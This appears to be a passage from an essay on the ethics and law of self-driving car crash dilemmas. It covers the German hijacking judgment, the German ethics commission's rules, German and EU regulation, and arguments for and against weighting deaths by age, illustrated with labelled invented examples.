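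*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* argues that Foot is too quick to let the driver kill one person rather than five. The paper takes a Kantian approach and separates duties of justice, which the state may enforce, from ethical duties, which it may not. It accepts that nobody may push the man off the footbridge, because even if he ought to jump, others may not force him to do what is ethically good. But if justice forbids violating one person's rights to save many people, the paper argues, it is unclear why it should permit violating one person's rights to avoid violating five people's. The person who dies could complain of being wronged in either case. The paper proposes that the law revise the conflicting duties, because the state cannot justly enforce both.

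### The hijacked airliner

In 2006, Germany's highest court had to decide whether parliament may authorise the state to kill innocent people to save others. The Aviation Security Act of 2005 was partly a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to an incident in January 2003, when an armed man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a hijacked light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. Section 14(3) let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. Only the defence minister or the minister's deputy in the government could give the order. Six people who said they often flew complained to the court that the Act allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime.

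The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. One reason was that the constitution does not let the federal government use military weapons in disaster relief. The other was the right to life, read together with the guarantee of human dignity. Parliament can pass laws that interfere with the right to life, but no such law may violate human dignity, which in general rules out turning a person into a mere object of the state.

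The court applied this to the passengers and crew. They are trapped and can't influence what happens to them, and the hijackers are already treating them as objects. If the state shoots the plane down, it also treats them as objects, because it kills them as a means of saving others and decides on its own whether they will live. The court did not weigh the number of people on board against the number on the ground.

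Thomson suggested testing whether a rescuer uses someone as a means by asking if the rescue would still work had that person vanished beforehand. By this test, shooting down the plane does not use the passengers as a means, since it would save the people on the ground just as well if the plane were carrying none. The court objected more broadly to the state disposing of people who have done nothing wrong and can do nothing to avoid it, even when their deaths contribute nothing to the rescue. On that understanding, redirecting a trolley could also violate dignity.

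The government's side could also argue that people on a hijacked plane are going to die anyway, so shooting it down shortens their lives by only minutes. Foot had accepted that sort of reasoning about the man in the cave, but the court held that a life has the same protection however little time it has left. It added that officials will usually not know that the passengers are beyond saving. Pilots' and cabin crew associations had told it that information from a hijacked plane is vague even in good weather, and that the situation on board can change within seconds.

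The judges rejected the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down, calling it an "entirely preposterous fiction". They also refused to treat hostages as part of the weapon. They left open whether citizens might have to give up their lives to save the state itself from destruction, because the Act concerned hijackings in general and not attacks of that kind.

The court agreed that the state has a duty to protect the lives of the people on the ground, who have a right to that protection. But the state generally has a wide choice of ways to fulfil this duty, and it may use only those that the constitution permits. The people on board have the same claim to protection. The court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carries only attackers, because they created the danger and could end it by turning away.

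The judges decided only that parliament may not declare in advance that shooting down an airliner is lawful. They did not say how a criminal court should treat a minister or pilot who did so anyway, so a court might still excuse the pilot, just as it might excuse Welzel's switchman.

### Rules 8 and 9

The judgment was an obvious precedent when the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. Its chairman, Udo Di Fabio, was a former judge of the Constitutional Court. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017, two of which deal directly with crashes that will kill somebody whatever the car does.

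Rule 8 concerns what the Commission called genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The Commission held that the right decision depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise these decisions or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It drew on criminal law, under which a court may excuse a driver who kills one person to save several, as it may excuse Welzel's switchman. Judges decide this afterwards, in light of the special circumstances, and the Commission did not think that programmers could turn such verdicts into general instructions.

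Rule 9 has four parts:

- It strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution.
- It prohibits offsetting victims against one another.
- It allows that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable".
- It forbids the parties who generate the risks of mobility to sacrifice people who are not involved.

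The middle two parts are hard to reconcile. A car that steers towards the smaller group to reduce injuries appears to do what the ban on offsetting forbids. The Commission explained that nobody knows at the time of programming who the victims will be, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally could be in the interest even of those it later harms. That reasoning could often justify choosing by the number of victims, but the Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. This time it followed the hijacking judgment, calling the individual "sacrosanct" and denying that anyone has a duty of solidarity to die for others.

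The Commission allowed for a possible exception where several people are already in immediate danger. Suppose a car is heading for three pedestrians walking side by side. It cannot miss them all, but by steering left it would hit only one of them. All three are already in its path, so steering left does not endanger anyone who was safe. The Commission thought minimising harm might be permissible in such cases, but recorded that its experts disagreed. Its members also could not agree on a consistent explanation of Rule 9 as a whole.

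The disagreement explains some of the wording of Rule 9. Members who accept the argument from equal risk could read "may be justifiable" as permission to save the larger group, while members who think the hijacking judgment applies to cars could read it as covering only measures that put no new person in danger, such as braking harder. An engineer cannot tell from the rule which reading to follow when the car can save two people only by steering towards a third.

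### What parliament enacted

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned parts of the rules into law. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority, so it may not spare a parked car at a pedestrian's expense. If every alternative would harm human life, the system may not give any further weight to personal characteristics.

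Parliament thus kept the ban on using personal features but left out the ban on offsetting. It also did not require cars to save the greater number. In the formula from the worked example, German law fixes the age weight at 1, so the car may not consider anyone's age. Section 1e leaves the action weight to the manufacturer, so it does not settle which way the car must go.

The requirement to reduce harm is a weak basis for inferring a duty to save as many people as possible, because it is worded generally and German lawyers fiercely dispute the point. The lack of an explicit ban in the Road Traffic Act doesn't make offsetting legal either, because an Act of parliament cannot override the constitution. If the constitutional guarantee of dignity forbids offsetting on the road, as most German legal scholars believe, the ban applies even though the Act doesn't repeat it.

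A Mercedes representative announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first in a crash. A government decree of June 2022 later covered situations in which a car can avoid endangering its occupants' lives only by endangering other people in traffic or uninvolved third parties. In those situations, protecting the other people must not rank below protecting the occupants. The decree does not require a car to sacrifice its passengers, and giving everyone equal rank satisfies it.

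The European Union adopted similar requirements in August 2022 in its technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted, the rules also require manufacturers to consider the vulnerability of road users. In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission had declined to recommend a solution for every dilemma and wanted the public to help find solutions. Arizona's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails, but has no provision for choosing between victims.

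| Document | Personal features | Counting lives | Occupants and other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission, 2017 | Prohibited | Offsetting prohibited, but general programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable" | Those who generate the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved |
| German Act, 2021 | Prohibited | A general duty to avoid and reduce harm | No specific provision |
| German decree, 2022 | No specific provision | No specific provision | Other people must not rank below occupants |
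| EU rules, 2022 | Prohibited | A general duty to minimise risks to safety | Other people must not rank below occupants |

### Kirchmair's objection

The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair thinks that the German legislature left out the most important part. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, limits when a state may kill and obliges states to take reasonable precautions against lethal dangers they know or should know about. Kirchmair infers from this that governments must regulate crash dilemmas themselves rather than leave companies to decide who lives and dies.

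He argues that no rule lets the state avoid responsibility for deaths. If the state requires cars to save the larger group, it is responsible for killing the smaller one. If it forbids this, it lets the larger group die when the technology could have saved them. Choosing at random would kill more people over many crashes than saving the larger group would. Since each policy interferes with somebody's right to life, the state has to justify whichever one it adopts.

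Kirchmair also denies that the hijacking judgment is a suitable model for cars. Shooting down an airliner almost certainly kills everyone on board. Before a car crash, nobody can predict very well whether a given path will end in a collision or whether the person struck will survive. He therefore thinks a crash program usually compares chances of avoiding harm and does not offset lives against each other. Passengers on a hijacked plane and people on the ground also face very different dangers, whereas road users face similar risks and might all prefer a rule that saves the larger group.

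The Convention also lacks the German constitution's express guarantee of dignity. Kirchmair draws on a case about the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow, where Russian forces used gas to end a hostage-taking. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the potentially lethal gas did not violate the hostages' right to life, and gave weight to their real chance of survival. Kirchmair concludes that Article 2 neither requires cars to save the greater number nor forbids them from doing so. But he thinks the duty to protect life may favour saving the larger group, even when people in the smaller group are almost certain to die.

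The Constitutional Court accepted that the state must protect the people on the ground, but denied that this duty could justify using a forbidden means. Kirchmair therefore needs some further reason why steering a car into someone is a permissible means. The Moscow case gives him only limited support because, as he acknowledges, the forces used the gas partly to rescue the people it endangered, while swerving a car into a pedestrian doesn't help her. He also admits that the exceptions listed in Article 2, such as defending someone against unlawful violence, don't fit car crashes, and that only a ruling from the European Court is likely to settle the matter.

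His appeal to probability is stronger, because the two kinds of case involve different uncertainties. A minister who orders an attack on an airliner can be nearly sure of killing the passengers but may be wrong about whether the hijackers were going to crash it, which is a reason not to shoot. In a car crash, the victim of a swerve may survive, which makes swerving easier to justify, but the people in the lane may also survive if the car doesn't swerve. Uncertainty favours swerving only if it reduces the danger to the person outside the lane more than the danger to the people in it.

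Kirchmair adds that the law already counts lives elsewhere, since it punishes genocide differently from murder and allows some civilian deaths in war if they are proportionate to the military advantage. But punishing more killings more severely does not imply that anyone may kill to prevent them. The rules of war support his argument better, because they permit attacks that foreseeably kill innocent people. However, they apply to armed conflict, and extending them to road traffic would require a separate argument.

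### When the car is already heading at someone

It isn't obvious which people a constraint on killing should protect when a car is already out of control. Hübner and White argue that crash software should give special protection to people who are "uninvolved" and minimise harm only among everyone else. They offer two definitions of "uninvolved" and leave open which one designers should use.

In one sense, uninvolved people are those who would be safe if the car took no action. They have a negative right not to be killed, while the people in its path have only a positive right to be saved. This distinction would rule out swerving into an occupied lane or onto an occupied pavement. In the other sense, whether people are uninvolved depends on their circumstances. A customer outside a café is uninvolved because she can reasonably expect to be safe there, has not chosen to enter traffic and gains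 nothing from the car. A motorist is involved because he has accepted some of the dangers of driving.

The two meanings of "uninvolved" can protect different people. Suppose a car is sliding off the road towards a café terrace and can steer back only by hitting a cyclist. If "uninvolved" means outside the car's present path, the constraint protects the cyclist, and the car continues into the terrace. If it means taking no part in traffic, the constraint protects the café's customers, and the car hits the cyclist.

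Hübner and White cite a 1976 paper by Thomson in support of the circumstantial meaning. She imagined five railway workers who had received a warning about the danger and extra pay for it. On the other track was a picnicker whom the mayor had invited there with a promise that it was safe. She thought that if the mayor is deciding, the picnicker has the stronger claim and the trolley should hit the five. Foot had also suggested that it may matter whether a potential victim was uninvolved in the threatened disaster.

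Such claims are weaker on ordinary roads. Many pedestrians have to cross them, nobody pays them for the danger, and a six-year-old has not agreed to anything. Saying that they accept the risk of being hit by a self-driving car is little better than saying that airline passengers consent to being shot down. The circumstantial meaning works best when the conflict is between the car's occupants and someone on the pavement, which is also the case that the last part of Rule 9 describes most clearly.

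The meaning based on the car's path has a different weakness. If a car that continues into a crowd kills the people in it, as Foot's driver would, those people have the same negative right as the person outside its path. Hübner and White acknowledge that Foot might see car crashes this way. If so, the constraint would protect nobody in particular, and the car would have to kill as few people as possible. Whether continuing counts as killing depends on whether a programmed omission is an act.

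Designers who adopt either version must also decide how much risk triggers it. Suppose staying in lane has a 90% chance of killing each of two pedestrians, and swerving has a 1% chance of killing a woman on the pavement. Swerving reduces expected deaths from 1.8 to 0.01. A strict constraint would still keep the car in its lane, which hardly anyone would want. If the software ignores such small risks and swerves, over a thousand similar crashes it will kill about ten people on the pavement and spare about 1,800 on the road. A supporter of the ban on offsetting has to explain why this is acceptable when killing one identified person to save two is not.

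## Whether a younger life should count for more

A ban on killing one person to save two does not settle what a car should do when it will kill one person on either path. If one of them is 20 and the other is 80, many people would want the car to spare the 20-year-old. In a harm calculation, that means giving the younger person's death an age weight above 1. People can have different reasons for wanting this, and the reasons lead to different weights. Solberg and Gamlund (2016), in *The badness of death and priorities in health*, point out that age indicates how many years someone has lived, how many they probably have left and what stage of life they have reached. Rules based on different facts from this list can contradict each other.

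Most of the arguments come from medicine, where hospitals have to decide who receives a donated heart or a scarce vaccine. To compare the rules, suppose that a newborn has about 80 years left, a 20-year-old has 60, a 40-year-old has 40 and an 80-year-old has 9.

### Years lost and years already lived

The simplest argument for giving a younger life more weight is that a younger person usually loses more by dying. This is based on the deprivation account, the view that death is bad for people because it takes away good life they would otherwise have had. Under the matching rule, a machine would minimise the expected number of life-years lost. A 20-year-old's death would then count 6.67 times as much as an 80-year-old's and 1.5 times as much as a 40-year-old's. A newborn's would count 1.33 times as much as a 20-year-old's.

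A rule that only adds up the years of life saved ignores who gets them. Suppose a woman of 30 has ten years to live because of an illness, and a man of 75 also has ten. Each would lose ten years in a fatal crash, so counting life-years gives the car no reason to spare one rather than the other. Anyone who still thinks the car should spare the woman is probably considering how much life each has already had.

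According to the fair innings argument, as the health economist Williams describes it in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), everyone is entitled to some normal span of health, perhaps 70 years. Anyone who dies sooner has missed something they were due, and anyone who lives longer is "living on borrowed time". Williams treated age at death as only a first approximation, because the quality of a life matters as well as its length. He concluded that fair innings requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would. A health service that maximised life-years would already favour a 20-year-old over an 80-year-old, and fair innings adds a second reason, so the age weight could rise above 6.67.

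Wagland's *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life* quotes a narrower version by John Harris, who proposed the survival lottery. Under this version, nobody should prolong the lives of people in or near old age if people who are not would die as a result. It has a cut-off and does not distinguish between people below it. If the cut-off is 70, a car has no reason to prefer someone of 20 to someone of 40, since neither has had a fair innings. But Williams described fair innings as an aversion to inequality, which suggests a graded version where a death counts for more the further it falls short of 70. The shortfall is 70 years for a newborn, 50 for a 20-year-old and 30 for a 40-year-old.

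An 80-year-old has no shortfall. If people who have not had their innings always take priority, a car would hit any number of 80-year-olds to spare one person of 69. Fair innings also gives no guidance when the people at risk are 75 and 95. A designer would have to combine it with some other rule.

### Complete lives

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, propose a combination of this kind. They examine eight simple principles for distributing scarce treatment and find none sufficient. Their complete lives system draws on five considerations. It favours younger people, people with a good prognosis and choices that save more lives. It uses lotteries between patients who are roughly equal, and in a public health emergency it also gives priority to people whose work will save others. The woman of 30 with ten years to live has a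 strong claim because she has not lived long, but her prognosis weakens it, since she is unlikely to live a complete life even if she survives.

The complete lives system gives people between roughly 15 and 40 the best chance of treatment, and young children and older people a lower one. Simply putting the youngest first would send most scarce treatment to infants, which Persad and colleagues think is wrong. They hold that the death of a 20-year-old woman is intuitively worse than the death of a two-month-old girl, because the woman has a developed personality and has begun projects that her death would leave unfinished, and other people have spent years caring for and teaching her.

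Persad and colleagues count the investment that people are morally entitled to have received by a given age, rather than what others have actually invested in them, so a poor adolescent ranks equally with a wealthy one. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) note in *Standing By Our Principles*, their reply to Kerstein and Bognar, that these critics also put adolescents before infants, though on a different basis.

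Not everyone shares this intuition. Solberg and Gamlund quote a paper in which Colleen Denny and Ezekiel Emanuel call death in childhood "particularly tragic" because children lose more future years and stages of life than adults do. Emanuel also proposed the complete lives system with two co-authors.

A car would need more precise instructions than the system provides. Persad and colleagues call the system "not an algorithm, but a framework". They say it is unclear whether to save one 20-year-old who could live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who could live another 10 years each. A hospital committee can discuss such a case when it arises, but software has to contain an age weight. A weight above 3 favours the 20-year-old, and a weight below 3 favours the 70-year-olds. The system also relies on facts about people that are easier to establish in a hospital. Identity documents show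 a patient's age quickly and accurately, as Persad and colleagues say, but a car would have to guess the age of someone in the road from their appearance.

### Time-relative interests

In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan offers another explanation of why it might be worse to die at 20 than in infancy, one that does not depend on what other people have invested. He starts from a thought experiment of Parfit's. A man's body is fatally injured, and a surgeon transplants each half of his brain into a different body. Two people wake up, both with his memories and character. The man cannot be both of them, since they are different people, yet he seems to have kept most of what mattered to him in staying alive. Parfit concluded that people have reason to care about their own future because of the connections that normally come with identity, such as remembering an experience or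 carrying out an earlier plan, and not because of identity itself.

McMahan accepts this conclusion but thinks the connections must run through the same working brain. Unlike identity, they come in degrees. On his account, a person's present interest in a future benefit is stronger when the benefit is larger and when she is more strongly connected now to the person who will enjoy it. A newborn could lose 80 years by dying, but she has no plans for those years and will remember nothing of her present life. She is so weakly connected to the adult she would become that her death is a smaller misfortune for her than a 20-year-old's is for him. Dying becomes a greater misfortune for her as she develops psychologically, even though she has fewer years ahead.

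McMahan gives no figures, but an invented example shows how his account might be used in a harm calculation. In this example, the next year of an adult's life counts in full, and each later year counts 2% less than the one before because the connections weaken over time. A 20-year-old's 60 years then add up to about 35, a 40-year-old's 40 years to about 28, and an 80-year-old's 9 years to about 8. If a newborn's connection to her future is only a tenth as strong, her 80 years add up to about 4. The 20-year-old's death counts about 4.2 times as much as the 80-year-old's, compared with 6.67 times if every year counted equally.

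Injuries are harder for this account. If an infant has only a weak interest in her later life, she seems to have only a weak interest in avoiding an injury that would damage it. McMahan, who discusses this problem for injuries before birth, used to answer that a lasting injury frustrates strong interests the child will have later, whereas death prevents her from ever having them. He now thinks this answer fails in many cases. A girl born with spina bifida may grow up to have a partner, friends and a vocation that she would not have had without the condition, and her actual life may satisfy her actual interests better than a life without it would have. If a car scored injuries as well as deaths, its designers would need some other argument for why it should avoid disabling a baby.

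In *The Badness of Dying Early*, Broome raises a problem for each of two interpretations of McMahan's account, but he defends the same intuition about infants on other grounds.

### Three pairs of people

The table shows whom a car would spare under each rule. It assumes that one person would certainly die on each path and that everyone involved has a normal life expectancy for their age.

| Ground for favouring the young | 20 and 80 | 20 and 40 | Infant and 20 |
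|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years lost | 20-year-old | 20-year-old | Infant |
| Fair innings, cut-off at 70 | 20-year-old | No preference | No preference |
| Fair innings, by shortfall from 70 | 20-year-old | 20-year-old | Infant |
| Complete lives | 20-year-old | Little or no preference | 20-year-old |
| Time-relative interests | 20-year-old | 20-year-old | 20-year-old |

Agreement that a 20-year-old should be spared over an 80-year-old is therefore poor evidence for any particular rule. A manufacturer could find that all its engineers agree on this, choose a rule that counts life-years because they are easy to calculate, and end up with a car that hits a 20-year-old to spare a baby. Some of those engineers might think the car should spare the 20-year-old instead.

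The rules also differ in how many older people a car could kill to spare one younger person. If everyone has the same chance of dying, a car that counts life-years could kill up to six 80-year-olds to spare one 20-year-old. With the invented figures for time-relative interests, the limit is four. Under a strict cut-off, there is no limit.

### The burden-of-disease weights

Health statisticians once used an explicit formula for the value of a year of life at each age. The Global Burden of Disease studies measure what populations lose through illness and early death in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. In the original method, a year lived at age *x* had the weight

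*C* × *x* × exp(−*βx*),

where exp is the exponential function, *C* is 0.1658 and *β* is 0.04. *Assessing the disease burden of Yi people by years of life lost*, a study of a county in China's Yunnan province, explains that *β* controls the shape of the curve, which peaks at age 1/*β*, or 25. The constant *C* keeps the total burden the same as it would be without the weights. A year of life has a weight of 1.52 at age 25, 1.34 at 40 and 0.54 at 80. At the moment of birth the weight is zero.

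These weights apply to years of life, whereas the age weight in a harm calculation applies to a whole death. To get a weight for a death, the statisticians added up the weighted years the person would have lived. They also discounted future years by 3% a year, so a healthy year ten years away counted for less than one now.

The World Health Organization's guide *The Global Burden of Disease concept* describes the age weights as the most controversial value choice in the DALY. Supporters based their case on surveys in which people tended to value a year of a young adult's life above a year in childhood or old age, although the results were not all consistent. Some critics argued that every year of life has equal value, and others that the weights did not match people's views. The Yunnan study left the weights out, explaining that China traditionally values the years of children and the elderly.

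Supporters of the weights also argued that the well-being of some age groups helps all of society flourish. Persad and colleagues object that the same argument would justify giving more weight to anyone who is economically productive. They think a year of life is equally valuable to people of all ages, and that the young should be favoured because they have had fewer years.

The 2010 study dropped both the age weights and the discounting after a consultation in July 2011 with 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists. The WHO then did the same. Mathers and Stevens (2013), in *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011*, explain that researchers had come to treat the DALY purely as a measure of lost health and no longer of social welfare, which made unequal weights hard to justify. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease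 assessments* gives the more practical reason that the change made DALYs easier to calculate and interpret.

Mathers and Stevens report how much one death counted for under each method. The first two columns of figures are for women, and the last is for both sexes.

| Age at death | 1990 method, with age weights and discounting | 1990 method, without either | WHO method, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 33.4 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
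| 20–24 | 34.1 | 60.6 | 69.6 |
| 40–44 | 22.2 | 41.1 | 49.7 |
| 80–84 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 12.5 |

With the age weights and discounting, a death at 20–24 counted 11 times as much as a death at 80–84. Removing both lowered the ratio to 8, and the WHO's newer life table, which assumes that people could live to about 92, lowered it further to 5.6. Younger adults' deaths still count for more without the age weights because older people have fewer years to lose. Dropping the weights also changed how a newborn's death compares with a young adult's, from counting slightly less to counting about a third more.

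Mathers and Stevens also report a proposal for counting stillbirths and newborn deaths that treats a fetus or infant as acquiring its full life potential gradually. Christopher Murray, who developed the DALY, and his colleagues replied that such considerations belong in social priorities and not in the basic measure of health. Their reply leaves open whether a hospital or a car should treat people differently by age. Solberg and Gamlund suggest that McMahan's account could replace the old weights and discounting.

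IHME, the institute at the University of Washington that led the 2010 study, confirms that the studies no longer use age weighting. A car that copied their method would minimise life-years lost and put babies first.

### The senior discount

American regulators had a more public dispute about age in 2003. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes a rule that would prevent deaths, it compares the cost with a sum called the value of a statistical life. Economists derive this figure from what people will pay to reduce a risk slightly, or what extra wages they will accept for a slightly higher one. If 100,000 people would each pay $61 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $6.1 million to prevent one expected death.

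The agency prepared two analyses of its Clear Skies proposal, which would have reduced pollution from power plants. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organisation, one analysis valued every life at $6.1 million, regardless of age. The other used $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for people over 70. Critics called the difference the "senior discount".

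In a harm calculation, those figures would give the younger person an age weight of about 1.61. That is much lower than the ratio of life-years and just below the 1.67 that would keep the car in its lane in the worked example.

Older Americans and public health groups protested strongly. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* called the method a "cynical tool" for making life-saving regulations look less beneficial. On 7 May 2003, the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that it would stop using the age adjustment. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* reported that the discount came from a 1982 British survey. On 30 May, John Graham, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, told other agencies that recent data did not support the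 discount.

The Federalist Society thought the episode showed how easily non-economists confuse economic value with moral value. The distinction is fair, but it also counts against using such figures in a car. A poor person may pay less than a rich person to avoid a risk, but that does not make the poor person's death less bad. Even if better surveys had shown that older people pay less for safety, that would not justify making a car more likely to hit them.

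The White House budget office issued new guidance, Circular A-4, in September 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains that, under the circular, agencies should not vary the value of a statistical life by age. They should also consider reporting results in life-years, and should use a larger value per year for senior citizens. If every life has the same total value, each year is worth more for people with fewer years left. Without discounting, $6.1 million spread over 60 years is about $102,000 a year, but over 9 years it is about $678,000.

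Official practice depends on the purpose. The burden-of-disease studies give every year of life the same weight, so a younger person's death counts for more. Circular A-4 gives every death the same value, which implies a higher value for each remaining year of an older person's life. For crashes, German and EU rules forbid a car to choose between people by age.

### An equal claim to the rest of one's life

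Defenders of equal weight can accept that a 20-year-old who dies loses more years than an 80-year-old but deny that a car should take this into account. Harris held that everyone's desire to stay alive is equally important and deserves equal respect. An 80-year-old who is killed loses all the life she had left, and she may have wanted it as much as any younger person wants theirs.

Taurek's refusal to add up losses is not enough to support equal weight, because 9 years can seem a smaller loss than 60 without any adding. A defender of equal weight has to go further and argue that the strength of people's claim to their remaining life does not depend on its length. The German Constitutional Court took a similar position about the passengers on a hijacked plane.

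One argument for the stronger claim is that the reasoning behind counting life-years applies to anything that affects life expectancy, not only age. Women tend to live longer than men, and in the 1990 burden-of-disease tables, a woman who died in her early eighties lost 7.56 years while a man lost 6.34. A car using those tables would count the woman's death for 19% more. The 2010 study adopted a single table for both sexes. Chronic illness and poverty also shorten lives, so a car that estimated life expectancy as accurately as possible would give less protection to people who were already badly off.

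Fair innings avoids much of this difficulty because it depends on the years people have already had. But calling an older person's years "borrowed time" implies a debt to repay. An 80-year-old did not take her last ten years from anybody, and a 20-year-old killed in a crash would have lived no longer if the older woman had died at 70. Supporters of fair innings can argue without the metaphor that someone who dies at 20 gets much less life than most people, and that when a car can prevent only one death, it is fairer to prevent that one.

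Laws in many countries prohibit discrimination by age, as they do by sex and race. Christoph Lütge, a member of the German ethics commission, applied the same principle to cars in the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he said that it should not decide by age, sex or physical condition, and that human dignity rules out an instruction such as "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame".

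Anti-discrimination laws usually allow more exceptions for age than for race. States set minimum ages for driving and pay pensions only to older people, and few people regard either practice as an insult. Supporters of priority for the young can therefore argue that age is a special case. Opponents answer that having to wait for a pension is very different from being the person a car steers towards.

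McMahan's essay supports a further reply, that it may be worse for a 20-year-old to die than for an 80-year-old, while killing either is equally wrong. He considers someone who cannot live more than another day and will spend it lying in bed. This person has very little interest in continuing to live, yet killing him painlessly still seems seriously wrong. McMahan explains this by the respect due to an autonomous person. Hospitals that give young patients priority are deciding whom to save, and Persad and colleagues designed their system for life-saving treatments that are persistently scarce. Arguments about who should get a heart may not justify a car steering into an 80-year-old and killing her. The wrongness of killing infants would need a separate explanation, since they are not yet autonomous.

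### Passing through every age

The usual answer to the charge of discrimination is that people change age but seldom change sex or race. Daniels, in *Justice between Age Groups*, accepts that some appeals to age are wrong in much the same way as appeals to sex or race. But he has also argued that treating age groups differently need not mean treating people unequally, because everyone ages. Persad and colleagues use this argument to defend the complete lives system. Everyone who is 65 now was once 25, and would have had priority then. Murray and Acharya defended the burden-of-disease weights similarly, arguing that everyone potentially lives through every age.

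The argument is strongest if people imagine planning for their own lives. Suppose a rule for cars would lower a person's risk of death by 1 in a million at age 20 and raise it by 2 in a million at age 80. Someone who expected to live under the rule all her life would gain 60 years × 1 in a million and lose at most 9 years × 2 in a million. Her life expectancy would rise, so she could sensibly choose the rule. Yet among equal numbers of people at the two ages, the rule would cause two deaths for every one it prevented. Planning for one's own life can therefore conflict with minimising expected deaths.

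It also depends on people getting the extra protection before they face the extra risk. Somebody who is 80 in 2026 was 20 in 1966, when no self-driving car could have given her priority. If manufacturers introduced such a rule now, she would face the extra risk in old age without ever having had the protection. She is like the people in Taurek's story who already know they live in the thinly populated south of the island. Daniels treats fairness between people born at different times as a separate problem from fairness between age groups.

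Supporters of the rule can answer that an 80-year-old has still had 60 more years of life than a 20-year-old. That is a reason to favour the 20-year-old, but it is the fair innings argument again, and it would apply even if the 80-year-old had never had priority at any age. The claim that everyone takes a turn does not justify the rule for people who are already old when it is introduced.

The claim is weaker still for infants. Older people who lose priority have already been young adults, but a baby who dies because the complete lives system puts a 20-year-old first never reaches the age at which she would have benefited. Persad and colleagues can defend the order by pointing to the 20-year-old's plans and upbringing, but not by arguing that the baby gets her turn too.

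### Frailty and the fewest deaths

Age can still affect whom a car hits even if a designer finds these arguments unpersuasive and sets every age weight to 1, because a harm calculation also uses each person's probability of dying. Older pedestrians are more likely than younger ones to die when a car hits them at the same speed. A car that uses this fact to minimise expected deaths will tend to steer towards the young.

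Suppose, as an invented example, that a car must hit one of two pedestrians, at the same speed in either case. One is 25, would otherwise live another 55 years, and has a 10% risk of dying if hit. The other is 75, would otherwise live another 12 years, and has a 25% risk. A car that minimises expected deaths hits the 25-year-old, who is more likely to survive. A car that minimises the expected loss of life-years hits the 75-year-old, because that loss is 0.25 × 12 = 3 years, compared with 0.10 × 55 = 5.5 years for the 25-year-old. The younger person's death would have to count more than 2.5 times as much as the older person's to outweigh the difference in frailty.

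A designer could forbid the car to use age even in its estimate of risk. The car would then rate the two pedestrians as equally likely to die if hit, and might choose between them at random. Each would have the same chance of being hit, but the older one would be two and a half times as likely to die. A weighted lottery could instead give both the same chance of dying, but the car would need data on how frail each person was and would have to hit the younger one in about 71% of cases.

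| Policy | 25-year-old's risk of death | 75-year-old's risk of death | Expected deaths | Expected life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hit the 25-year-old | 10% | 0% | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| Always hit the 75-year-old | 0% | 25% | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Choose at random | 5% | 12.5% | 0.175 | 4.25 |
| Equalise the risks of death | 7.1% | 7.1% | 0.143 | 4.8 |

Each policy, except perhaps the second, arguably treats the two people equally in some respect. Always hitting the younger person gives every death the same weight, choosing at random gives both people the same chance of being hit, and the weighted lottery gives them the same chance of dying. Over a thousand such crashes, choosing at random would cause about 175 deaths, compared with 100 if the car always hit the younger person. The ban on using age would therefore cause about 75 more deaths, but it would spare about 50 people aged 25 who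 would have died under the policy with the fewest deaths.

The size of the effect depends on speed. Statisticians often model the risk of death with a logistic curve, which rises slowly at low speeds, steeply in the middle and slowly again as it approaches 100%. In the simplest version, age multiplies the odds of dying by the same factor at every speed. The odds in this example are 1 to 9 for the 25-year-old and 1 to 3 for the 75-year-old, so the factor is 3. At a speed that gives the younger person a 1% risk, the older person's risk is about 2.9%. At a speed that gives the younger person a 50% risk, the older person's risk is 75%, which is one and a half times as high.

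On this invented curve, a car that minimises deaths hits the younger pedestrian at every speed. A car that minimises life-years lost always hits the older one, because the younger person has about 4.6 times as many years to lose and the older person's risk of dying is never more than three times as high. With an age weight of 2, the car hits the younger person in slower crashes and the older person once the younger person's risk rises above 25%.

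Lütge's principle would forbid a car to rely on physical condition as well as age, so the car could not use frailty to decide whom to hit. Removing an "age" field from the software would not ensure this, because a system trained on the outcomes of past crashes could learn that people who walk slowly or use a stick are more likely to die, and use those signs without estimating anyone's age. Its designers would have to check whether the risk estimates differed between older and younger pedestrians, and then decide whether to remove the difference even though more people would die.

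## Whether a programmed omission is an act

The car in the worked example also needs an action weight, whatever its designer decides about age. The formula applied that weight to swerving, on the assumption that a car that stays in its lane only lets people die. A driver who freezes at the wheel might say he did nothing, but a manufacturer can't say so as easily if it decided months earlier that its cars would stay in their lanes, tested them and sold thousands.

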